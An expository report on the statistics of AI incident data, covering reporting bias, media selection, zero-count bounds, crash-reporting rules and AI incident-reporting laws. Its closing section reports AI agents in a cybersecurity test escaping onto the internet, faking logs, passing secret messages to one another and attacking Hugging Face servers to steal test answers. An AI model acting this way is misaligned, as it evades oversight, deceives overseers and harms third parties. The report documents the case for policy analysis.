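Insurers would like a figure for AI that works like road deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to approximate one for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. It compared how fast incidents and usage had grown since 2023, but didn't estimate a rate of harm.

Their incident index averages four series:

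- generative-AI incidents in AIID
- lawsuits involving generative AI
- OpenAI's content-moderation figures
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports of suspected child exploitation

The usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, with spending counted twice. By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 value.

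The ratio falls whichever single series is left out, ending between 11.2% and 30.9%. Of the 45 ways to leave out one or two series, the ratio falls in 44. It rises sharply when both AIID and the lawsuits are left out, partly because the company data for 2023 are incomplete.

However, leaving out series can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Dividing incidents by usage adjusts for exposure, but the result still depends on both the harm per use and the share of harms reported. If harm per use had stayed the same and the share reported had fallen to a fifth, the ratio would look much as it does. Some decline in that share seems likely, since journalists and volunteer editors could hardly have handled 19 times as many stories within two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the AIID series.

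Trout and colleagues also say that three annual data points are too few to establish a statistical trend, and they call the construct validity of the incident index weak because it mixes actual harms, allegations in lawsuits and misuse that companies stopped. The size of the decline depends heavily on which series is used. AIID incidents divided by business spending fell to 8.7% of the 2023 level. The one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions relative to ChatGPT messages, fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level in 2025. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may be hiding a larger improvement there, which is possible, but the data can't confirm it.

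### What a count of zero means

Many systems have no recorded incidents at all. A clean record can put an upper limit on the rate of harm, but only if we know the exposure and the reporting probability. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is:

(1 − p)^n

If a system has n uses and no recorded incidents, the upper limit on its rate of harm per use, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would make the chance of seeing no incidents 5%. This limit is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100,000 uses with no incidents, the limit is about 3 per 100,000, provided that every harm would have been recorded. If only 1% of harms reach the database, the 100,000 uses provide only as much evidence as 1,000 fully observed ones, and the limit rises to about 300 per 100,000.

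Even in a laboratory, where researchers can check every response, a test with no failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 puts it below 0.14%. A system with a rate of 0.14% could produce about 1,400 harmful outputs in a million similar queries. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass a 313-prompt test with no failures 73.1% of the time.

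Zero counts are also of little use for ranking. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes comparing a model before and after further training when 2,000 runs of each produce no failures. Zero failures don't establish either version's failure rate, so the comparison can't show whether the training helped. The paper's solution is to alter the model so that the failure is more common, measure the rate there, and work back to the original rate, but nobody can do this with a public incident database.

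A system with incidents may be safer than one without. Suppose one system has 20 incidents in 100 million uses and another has none in 10,000, with every harm recorded. The first has an observed rate of 0.02 per 100,000, while the second could have a rate as high as 30 per 100,000. A database that lists only incidents would show 20 for the first system and none for the second. Published test results can also omit the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% with no denominator might not even mean zero events, since the figure could have been rounded.

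### Harms that someone prevented

Incidents may also be missing because someone acted on a warning. Suppose an analyst in 2024 had correctly predicted 12 million self-harm conversations for 2025 and expected chatbots to keep failing in 60% of them, for a forecast of 7.2 million harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations, because OpenAI improved its models. The forecast would look 80% too high, even if it was right about what would have happened without the improvements.

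A good ranking can also look wrong because developers acted on it. If they fix the failure at the top of the list, it may then cause fewer incidents than the failures below it. A fair test needs a record of what developers changed and when, and preferably a comparison group that didn't get the change. For example, when a company introduces a safeguard in stages, the users still waiting for it can show how much harm to expect without it. Deliberately withholding a safeguard from people at risk would be much harder to justify.

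The index from Trout and colleagues counts prevented harms, such as banned accounts and removed content, so it can rise simply because a company gets better at catching misuse. They argue that this inflates the incident count, and that their ratio has therefore fallen by more than they report. But the index measures growth since 2023, so a constant share of prevented harms would cancel out, and their argument holds only if that share has grown.

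### Catastrophes that have not happened

Some risk scores concern events that nobody has yet observed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed catastrophic risks, mainly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Analysts typically model such a risk as a chain of steps, then estimate the probability of each step and the damage at the end.

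The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Without any catastrophes, the rule for zero counts is almost no help, because four years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a constant annual probability above about 53%. As Jackson and colleagues point out, waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for the events the models are meant to help prevent. Smaller incidents can provide a partial check, but sources often disagree about how much damage those incidents did. Attacks carried out without AI, which could serve as a baseline, are also getting harder to find.

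One of the workshop's two main suggestions was to measure a model's internal quality, for instance by changing its inputs to see which ones affect the result, or by checking whether the most important variables stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. These tests show where better data would matter most. But like the simulation used to check CORTEX, they measure stability, so a model could pass them and still be wrong.

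The other suggestion, partial validation, uses outside evidence. Researchers can run a randomised trial, called an uplift study, to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the result with the risk model's estimate for that step before adding the result to the risk model, because data already used to set an estimate can't independently test it.

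Checking each step separately doesn't validate the whole chain. Suppose an attack has three steps and attackers succeed at each one 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the same 10% of attackers succeed at all three steps, one in 10 does. The estimate for the whole attack could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 even if separate trials confirmed the figure for every step. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others.

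Incident records can help with the narrower task of checking a risk model's assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing each assumption with its evidence and reviewing it when new information arrives. If a model assumes that only experts can carry out a certain attack, one well-documented case of a novice doing it with AI would disprove that, whatever the exposure or the reporting probability. But the record would have to show what the AI contributed, which software vulnerability databases usually leave out.

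## Reporting bias and media selection

The formula for the expected number of records uses a single reporting probability. In practice, this is the product of several probabilities, because a harm has to pass through a series of stages before it appears in a public database, and some harms drop out at each one.

### Six stages from harm to record

Consider two failures. A shop's chatbot gives a customer a racist answer, and a screenshot of it goes viral. Meanwhile, a benefits agency's software wrongly flags a claim as suspicious, and the agency refuses to pay. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that either case would have to pass:

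1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. This stage loses harms that people mistake for bad luck. The customer sees the racist answer at once, but the claimant may assume that she didn't qualify.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. This stage loses harms from software that works in the background. The customer knows she is using a chatbot, whereas the refusal letter may not mention software at all.
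3. Recording: evidence has to exist and survive. This stage loses cases that nobody wrote down or saved. The benefit claim does better here, because the agency keeps a file and many customers never take a screenshot.
4. Disclosure: the evidence has to reach someone who will make it public. This stage loses harms that embarrass the victim, that companies settle privately or that governments keep secret.
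5. Capture: the database has to pick up the story. This stage loses stories in languages that its contributors don't read and in outlets that they don't follow.
6. Scope: the story has to fit the database's definition. This stage loses patterns with no single event, such as an audit which finds that an agency wrongly refused thousands of claims.

In the invented figures below, each percentage is the share of the remaining cases that get through the stage.

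| Stage | Offensive chatbot answer | Wrongly refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 50% |
| Attribution | 100% | 20% |
| Recording | 50% | 80% |
| Disclosure | 40% | 25% |
| Capture | 25% | 10% |
| Scope | 100% | 50% |
| All six | 5% | 0.1% |

The chatbot answer is 50 times as likely to reach the database, although the two cases' chances of passing any one stage never differ by more than a factor of five. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that would have a low chance of passing nearly every stage: a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

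### Victims and companies that stay silent

Reporting bias arises because some victims and companies are more willing than others to report what happened. For deepfake investment scams, the resulting undercount seems to be very large. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) that matched a question about US residents losing money to such scams in 2025. In the same year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share applies here, the 4,400 complaints represent about 92,000 victims, or more than 4,000 for every AIID record.

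This comparison is rough. One AIID record can cover many victims, people who lose large sums may be more likely to complain, and a complaint that mentions AI may not involve a deepfake. But victims often can't tell that a video was fake. About 62,000 of the complaints the FBI received that year concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media, so the victims who mentioned AI may be a small minority of those deceived with its help.

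Companies rarely publish their own accounts of incidents, although AIID has encouraged developers and deployers to do so. AIID's editors tag these accounts as responses. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only 5 were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer. None of the 5 had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

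### What news editors choose

Media selection occurs when journalists and editors decide which available stories to cover. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared these choices across six countries. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to identify 12,385 that described negative effects of AI. The model then sorted the effects into the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. On a sample of 300 effects, its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own.

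The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered three of the domains. One article can cover several.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |

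The countries differed significantly in six of the seven domains, all except privacy and security. The difference in how the domains rank matters most for testing a risk score. Socioeconomic harm ranks first in the US and South Africa, while malicious use ranks first in the other four countries. A score that puts malicious use first would therefore pass a test against British news but not one against American news.

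The six countries may suffer different harms, and the study has no separate measure of how often each harm occurs. Its comparison within the US is better evidence of selection, because American outlets have much the same events to choose from. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets by the outlet's political leaning. Among right-wing outlets, 43.1% of articles covered malicious use and 25.7% covered socioeconomic harm. Among left-wing outlets, the shares were 36.2% and 36.7%. Right-of-centre outlets gave socioeconomic harm a larger share than any other group did, 40.2%, so the pattern doesn't change steadily from left to right.

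Outlets can also cover different harms under the same label. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. The left-wing ones included reports on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match.

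These percentages count articles rather than incidents, so one famous case can outweigh dozens of obscure ones. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles on their filtered list, because the rest were behind paywalls or sign-up pages or had disappeared. Right-wing outlets contributed only about 460 of the US articles.

For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports of specific events into 54,386 incidents. Coverage was uneven. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, while 3.5% had more than 20 and one had 151. Since so many incidents were reported only once, many others were probably never reported at all.

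Journalists' interests also change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on AIID's blog, grouped the database's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, and by 2019 attention had moved to algorithms with broader social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about generative AI surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus. That is plausible, but they had no data on how many robots were in use or how often robots hurt people.

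### What databases take from the news

Database editing also introduces bias. According to Richards and colleagues, only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach AIID, and almost all of those come from English-language reports. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors have submitted one, so the interests of a few people can determine how large a category looks. Seven incidents in the 2025 data concern ShotSpotter, a system that US police use to locate gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues warn that this focus may reflect the small team of database editors who submitted many of the reports.

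RiskNet uses software to find its articles, but its developers chose which sources to search. Two-thirds of its event reports come from one commercial collection of negative AI news in Chinese. For the large open news archives, the software first discards any article whose main keywords don't match a list of AI terms. An article about a benefit refused by "the computer" would probably be discarded. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on articles already in AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, and it kept 95.6% of them. But someone had already linked those stories to AI, so the test doesn't measure how many less obvious stories the filter misses.

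A later step removes reports that discuss a risk without describing a specific event, about two-thirds of the 777,100 risk-related reports. Zhang and colleagues need specific events to match articles with one another, but this step probably also removes much of the coverage of gradual harms.

### How a record can reverse a ranking

Suppose harm A occurs 1,000 times in a year and harm B occurs 10,000 times, and that 5% of A's cases and 0.1% of B's reach the database. The database will then hold 50 records of A and 10 of B. Judging by the record counts, A would appear five times as common as B, even though B is ten times as common as A.

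When B is the more common harm, the order survives only if:

reporting probability of A / reporting probability of B < frequency of B / frequency of A

In this example the left side is 50 and the right side is 10, so the order reverses.

In a longer ranking, the condition has to hold for every pair. If all we know is that reporting probabilities differ by at most a factor of 50, we can trust the order of two harms only when one has more than 50 times as many records as the other. Few pairs differ by that much. In CORTEX, "discriminatory outcomes" had only 19 times as many incidents as "feedback loop abuse", so a 50-fold difference in reporting could reverse the order of even this pair.

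### Selection on severity

Severe harms are easier to notice than minor ones and make better news stories, so an incident database will overrepresent them. This distorts the correlation between a risk score and recorded severity, even if every severity rating is correct. In the invented example below, low-scored and high-scored systems each cause 1,000 harms, and the database records 1% of the minor harms and 50% of the severe ones.

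| | Minor harms | Severe harms | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scored systems, all harms | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| High-scored systems, all harms | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Low-scored systems, database | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| High-scored systems, database | 5 | 250 | 98% |

The correlation between score and severity is 0.44 across all harms but 0.25 among those in the database. The score is equally good in both cases, but nearly every recorded harm is severe, which leaves little variation in severity to predict.

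Selection can also make a useless score look good if some groups report only their worst cases. Verizon's survey of data breaches, which covers all kinds of cyberattacks, seems to contain an example. In the year to October 2024, confirmed breaches made up about 28% of recorded incidents in the financial sector as a whole but about 87% of those at large firms. The following year, the shares were 34% and 96%. Mengesha and colleagues think that large firms deal with less serious incidents internally, so outsiders hear mainly about breaches. A score that rated large firms as riskier would appear to predict severity very well.

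The opposite error is also possible. If journalists covered minor failures only at companies with bad reputations, and those companies had high risk scores, high-scored systems would seem to cause milder harm than low-scored ones.

### Adjusting for media attention

One way to correct for media selection is to add a measure of attention, such as Google search interest, to the statistical model. A rise in reported incidents then counts as a rise in risk only if it is larger than the extra attention would explain.

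The number of articles attached to each incident in AIID ranges from 1 to 58, but it isn't a good measure of media coverage. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the articles about an incident. One of these contributors told the researchers that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting, or when time ran out.

Even a perfect measure of attention would not fully correct incident counts, because attention is partly a result of harm. If a chatbot begins to injure more people, searches and articles about it will increase, and adjusting for that whole increase will hide a real rise in risk. A general measure of interest in AI also can't correct for differences in coverage between types of harm, such as voice cloning and refused benefit claims. Adjustment can't help at all when no cases of a harm reach the database,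 because there is no count to adjust.

### Worst-case bounds on unreported harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose bounding the effect of missing incidents with a method from the economist Charles Manski. The researcher calculates the result under the most extreme assumptions about the missing cases, rather than guessing what those cases are like. Srivastava and Sah don't apply the method to data, but the example of harms A and B shows how it works.

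The database holds 50 records of A and 10 of B. If half of all harms are missing, there are 60 unrecorded cases. A would lead by 110 to 10 if all of them were cases of A, and B would lead by 70 to 50 if all of them were cases of B. A is certain to be ahead only if fewer than 40 cases are missing, which is less than 40% of all harms. In the full example, 10,940 of the 11,000 harms are missing, so A's share of all harms could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9%. The true share, 9%, is within these bounds, but they are too wide to test a score.

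Incident counts become more useful once we know something about reporting rates. Suppose a database holds 50 records of harm A and 10 of harm B, and surveys show that between 2% and 10% of A's cases reach the database, but only between 0.05% and 0.2% of B's. Leaving aside chance variation in the counts, A occurred between 500 and 2,500 times and B between 5,000 and 20,000 times. These ranges don't overlap, so B is more common even though it has fewer records. Rough estimates of reporting rates can therefore be enough to test a ranking.

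Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an association. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A ratio of 5 has an E-value of about 9.5, which means a hidden common cause would have to raise both the supposed cause and the harm by at least that factor to explain the whole association. Unequal reporting can explain it with a smaller factor. If cases of harm A are five times as likely as cases of harm B to reach the database, the record will show a ratio of 5 even when the two harms are equally common. The E-value would therefore overstate how robust the comparison is.

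### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists apply the same idea, called capture–recapture, to lists of patients. For two incident databases, the formula would be:

estimated total = records in the first × records in the second / records in both

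Suppose that 10,000 harms occur and that two databases each independently record 1,000 of them. About 100 will appear in both, so the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 100 = 10,000, which matches the true number. Now suppose that only 2,000 of the harms make the news and that each database independently records half of those. Each still has 1,000 records, but about 500 appear in both, so the estimate falls to 2,000. It covers only the harms that made the news and leaves out the other 8,000.

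AI incident databases are probably closer to the second case. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draw on largely overlapping sources. The total estimated from AIID and the MIT tracker would equal the number of incidents in AIID, because the tracker relabels AIID's own incidents.

Failing to match two databases' entries for the same event has the opposite effect, because the overlap looks too small and the estimated total comes out too large. When Zhang and colleagues tested their grouping software on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups because it split some incidents into several. A database of Chinese news and one of American news would also overlap very little, because they cover different places.

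The method works better when the second list doesn't depend on the news, as with the crash reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars.

### Whether stable biases cancel in trends

Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident databases are biased but argue that stable biases cancel out in comparisons between periods, as long as the method of measurement stays the same. This is arithmetically correct. If 1% of harms reach the database every year, a rise from 10,000 harms to 20,000 will appear as a rise from 100 records to 200, which gives the right growth rate even though both counts are far too low.

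Their figures on investment scams loosely fit this argument. Matching AIID records rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, a factor of 1.6. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, a factor of 1.5. But the FBI's totals include fraud that didn't involve AI, and a rise from 13 to 21 could easily be due to chance.

The share of incidents that get reported is also likely to change over time. Surprising incidents are more likely to make the news, and a new kind of harm becomes less surprising as it spreads. If a harm grows from 1,000 cases in one year to 5,000 in a later year, while the share that reaches the database falls from 5% to 1%, the database gains 50 records in both years and doesn't show the growth. Publicity can instead increase reporting by prompting people to come forward, as sometimes happens with the side effects of drugs.

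The sources also change over time. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Growth measured from 2022 to 2023 would therefore combine the recovery in data collection with the surge of interest in ChatGPT. RiskNet's main Chinese source begins in October 2023, so RiskNet's counts could jump at that point even if the number of actual incidents did not. The FBI's report had no dedicated section on AI until the 2025 edition, so there is no 2024 figure to compare with the 4,400 complaints.

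Even if each harm's reporting rate stays constant, the total number of records across several harms can fall while the total number of cases rises. Suppose that harm A falls from 1,000 cases to 500 and harm B rises from 10,000 to 20,000, while 5% of A's cases and 0.1% of B's reach the database throughout. Total cases grow by 86%, from 11,000 to 20,500, but records fall from 60 to 45. Trends are therefore more reliable for one narrowly defined harm at a time. They can test a forecast that this harm will grow, but not a claim that it is more common than another, because different reporting rates bias the comparison.

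## Mandatory reports and company disclosures

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report, within ten days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death, according to *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of self-driving crashes. Companies must also report how many miles their cars drive in autonomous mode. Because California's record doesn't depend on news coverage and includes mileage, it comes closer than any news-based database to meeting two of the five premises, known exposure and known reporting probability.

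In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues use California's collision counts as ground truth to test the AI Incident Database (AIID). If the two records agreed, we would have more reason to trust AIID on harms that have no official record.

### AIID against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues collected 75 AIID incidents involving cars, dated from July 2014 to February 2025, and 793 collision reports from California. They compared the two records month by month, starting in January 2019.

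The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so AIID's count explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the official count. News can take time to appear, but shifting AIID's series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to only 0.199, with AIID two months behind. That result was still not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how high the month's count is for that series and whether the count is rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was therefore:

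(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

An algorithm searched each series for lasting shifts in the number of incidents. It found five in the official record and three in AIID, and only two of the dates matched.

AIID missed, for example, a drop in collisions at the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its official collision count fell from between six and eight a month to almost zero. AIID's count of car incidents rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage.

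### Sparse counts and mismatched scope

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper compares, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the official record was in that phase, so the two sources could have agreed in at most 39 months, or 46%. They agreed in 13 of those 39, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Agreement in those months was still poor, at 33%, but better than the 15.3% across all 85.

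Sparse counts limit the correlation too. Suppose that California's count averages 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that AIID records a random 8% of them. The expected correlation would be only about 0.4, even though the sample is unbiased. The observed 0.123 is well below that, so sparse counts probably don't explain the whole result.

With so few incidents, the phases also depend on arbitrary thresholds. In AIID's full 128-month series, 26 months switch from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated" when the upper threshold rises to 0.5 standard deviations. The paper gives this threshold as 0.3, but its published phase counts match a threshold of 0.5.

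The two records also cover different events. AIID's 75 incidents come from several places and include crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, as well as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which cannot appear in a list of test-car collisions. California's record contains minor scrapes that few newspapers would cover. The comparison shows that AIID is a poor substitute for California's collision count, but it is weaker evidence about whether AIID tracks serious crashes. A fairer test would limit AIID to cars on test in California and California's record to collisions with injuries.

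The paper's month count also doesn't match its dates. It gives the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but its percentages fit 85 months, since 13 out of 85 is 15.3%. The paper's month numbering fits a January 2019 start, so the extra 11 months may come after AIID's data ended. If they were counted as months without incidents, removing them would raise the agreement to 13 out of 74, or 17.6%, and kappa to only about 0.07. The abstract of the 2026 workshop version of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* repeats the kappa of 0.062 and gives no month count.

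The matching shifts are weaker evidence than they look. Every shift in either series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the algorithm seems to have considered only every fifth month, or about 14 possible dates. Three dates chosen at random from these would match at least two of the five official ones about a quarter of the time.

### What experts can read from AIID

Abraham and colleagues still see a use for AIID. They argue that people who know an industry can draw sound conclusions from its incident reports even when a statistical model can't, and they try this themselves.

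They first excluded the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and the few incidents outside California. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the miles driven. In the remaining reports, they identified three turning points: the first Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say they can identify two of the most important shifts in their charts from these events.

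The match is loose, since the official shifts nearest to Cruise's arrival and exit came six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. The readers also wrote the paper and already knew the industry's history. A stronger test would have independent experts write down their dates from AIID alone before seeing California's record.

Even a perfect match would not help much with risk scores, because the method assumes that cars don't become more dangerous, which rules out one of the changes a risk score is supposed to detect. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading finds changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

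### The federal crash-reporting order

Like California, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has compulsory reporting. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required the companies it names to report certain crashes nationwide. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but need a human driver to keep watching the road.

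A crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current thresholds:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
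| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The last row dates from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. If another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi and caused $800 of damage, the company had to report it in May 2025 but not in July. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. Both changes lower the number of reports without making any car safer, so a researcher comparing 2024 with 2026 has to remove the older reports that no longer qualify.

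Mengesha and colleagues found 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in the federal data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Much of the increase is probably due to more driving. Waymo, which accounts for 68% of the reports, passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, doubling its total in about seven months. NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 such crashes a year over the next three years.

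The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage, explaining that the order is an early-warning system for safety defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems.

Crash rates based on outside mileage figures can mislead. Waymo had about 49% of the miles in a trade association's total in May 2025. Dividing share of reports by share of miles, for Waymo and for its competitors combined, would give Waymo 2.2 times as many reported crashes per mile. But the reports and the miles cover different periods, and perhaps different companies, so this ratio is weak evidence of who drives more safely.

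The chance that a crash is reported also varies between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems usually record crashes in detail, whereas many Level 2 cars send little data back to the manufacturer. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer that monitors its cars closely may therefore report more crashes than one that doesn't, even if its cars crash less often.

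Companies must report a crash even if they haven't verified the allegation. They can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the report confidential, including the written description, which a researcher would need to judge what the software contributed. NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses.

Comparing automated cars with human drivers requires a second set of crash records, which has a different reporting threshold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) combines the federal reports with NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, which is based on police reports. Companies must report many minor automated crashes that a human driver would never report to the police, so comparing raw counts would make automated cars look worse than they are.

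Despite these problems, a compulsory record has a major advantage over AIID because a written rule states which events it should include. For driverless fleets that record their own crashes, the federal reports of deaths and hospital trips are probably fairly complete. With reliable mileage for each company, researchers could use these reports to test whether a score ranks those fleets correctly. They could not use the Level 2 reports this way, because nobody knows how many crashes the manufacturers never hear about.

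California is moving towards better exposure data. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require data on miles travelled and new reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The rules also expand collision reporting, so the state's collision count may jump for reasons unrelated to safety.

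### Which AI incidents companies must report

General AI laws set much higher reporting thresholds than the rules for cars. The table draws on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

| Law | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulators | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
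| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | New York State, where a new agency will monitor incidents | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

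SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

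The California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York originally planned its own definition, based on death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but the final RAISE Act adopts California's.

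Little of this information will reach the public. The text of SB 53, as published by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but according to CalMatters (2025), officials may first remove details that companies regard as trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the incidents reported to it. Reports under the EU AI Act also go to regulators rather than to a public database.

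An annual summary would be of little use for testing a risk score, because outside researchers couldn't check the severity of each incident or code it themselves. The thresholds are also so high that the totals may be close to zero for years, which would not show that the models were safe.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most prominent AI incident of 2026 fell below California's threshold. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test in June and July exploited a software flaw and reached the internet without permission. They faked parts of their activity logs and left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, trying to steal the answers to the test.

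On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The first three situations in the law clearly did not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth comes closest, because the agents falsified logs. Whether it applied depends on whether the test was designed to provoke deception and whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

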